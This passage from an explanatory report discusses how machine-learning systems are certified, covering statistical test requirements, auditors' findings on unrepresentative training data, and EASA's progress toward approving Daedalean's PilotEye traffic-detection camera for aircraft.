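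- a definition of the application domain, including a sampling procedure from which anyone can draw independent test cases
- minimum performance requirements based on the intended use, legal obligations and acceptable risk
- a statistical test of those requirements on independently drawn cases

The sampling procedure is the most valuable element. Unlike an operational design domain, it specifies how often each condition occurs, and another laboratory can follow it to repeat the test. It also builds independence into the test.

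Auditors have found that developers often use training and test data that do not represent the conditions in which the system will operate. Some developers trained and tested a system intended for all of Europe only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Others imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters, so neither the training data nor the test data included the real conditions. *Functional trustworthiness* reports that even advanced developers struggle to implement and document the principles in a form that auditors can certify.

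The certificate is not an official approval and lies outside both accredited certification and the assessments the EU's AI Act requires. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the 2021 white paper initially focused on low-risk uses of supervised learning, and that other auditors cannot apply the catalogue directly because it is not public. The required performance may also be modest. A system that must be right in 99% of cases can pass at 95% confidence with 299 independent cases and no errors, while the braking alert needs 50 times as many cases.

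### Approvals so far

Medicine has a precedent for official approval based on measured error rates. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease, after a trial with 900 patients in which the software found about 87% of the cases it was meant to detect. No aviation authority appears to have announced a comparable approval by early December 2026.

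The leading candidate is PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that looks for other aircraft. AOPA, a pilots' association, describes it as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance equipment that can spot a glider that isn't transmitting its position. Its expected approval date has moved repeatedly. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) reported that the company hoped for approval in early 2025. In June 2025, when EASA and the FAA had completed two of four planned audits, AIN (2025) gave the end of that year. EASA's programme manager later mentioned early 2026. In September 2026, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still presented PilotEye as on its way to general aviation.

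ASDNews (2025) reported that the Destinus group had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and would continue its civil work while speeding up defence applications. Daedalean's earlier landing system was used in flight tests for a joint research project with the FAA, which published the results in 2022. Daedalean says the aim was to find out whether EASA's style of learning assurance could satisfy the FAA's intentions for future policy, so the project did not approve a product.

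Warning systems for runway overruns are another possible route. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected them to come before traffic detection. EASA has since certified one for Embraer's E-Jet E2 aircraft, according to CAPA's *Embraer receives EASA certification for ROAAS technology on E-Jet E2 aircraft*. Conventional software can also do this job, so the certificate does not by itself show that EASA has approved a learned component.

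If EASA approves PilotEye, it will do so only partly on statistical evidence. EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for novel designs. The one for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires applicants to meet every applicable objective of the original concept paper and sets no error-rate threshold of its own. EASA justified the condition by citing gaps in the existing rules on explainability and ethics. Daedalean is also seeking assurance level C, the highest that EASA currently accepts for learned components. The audits for that level examine how the company planned, built and verified the software.
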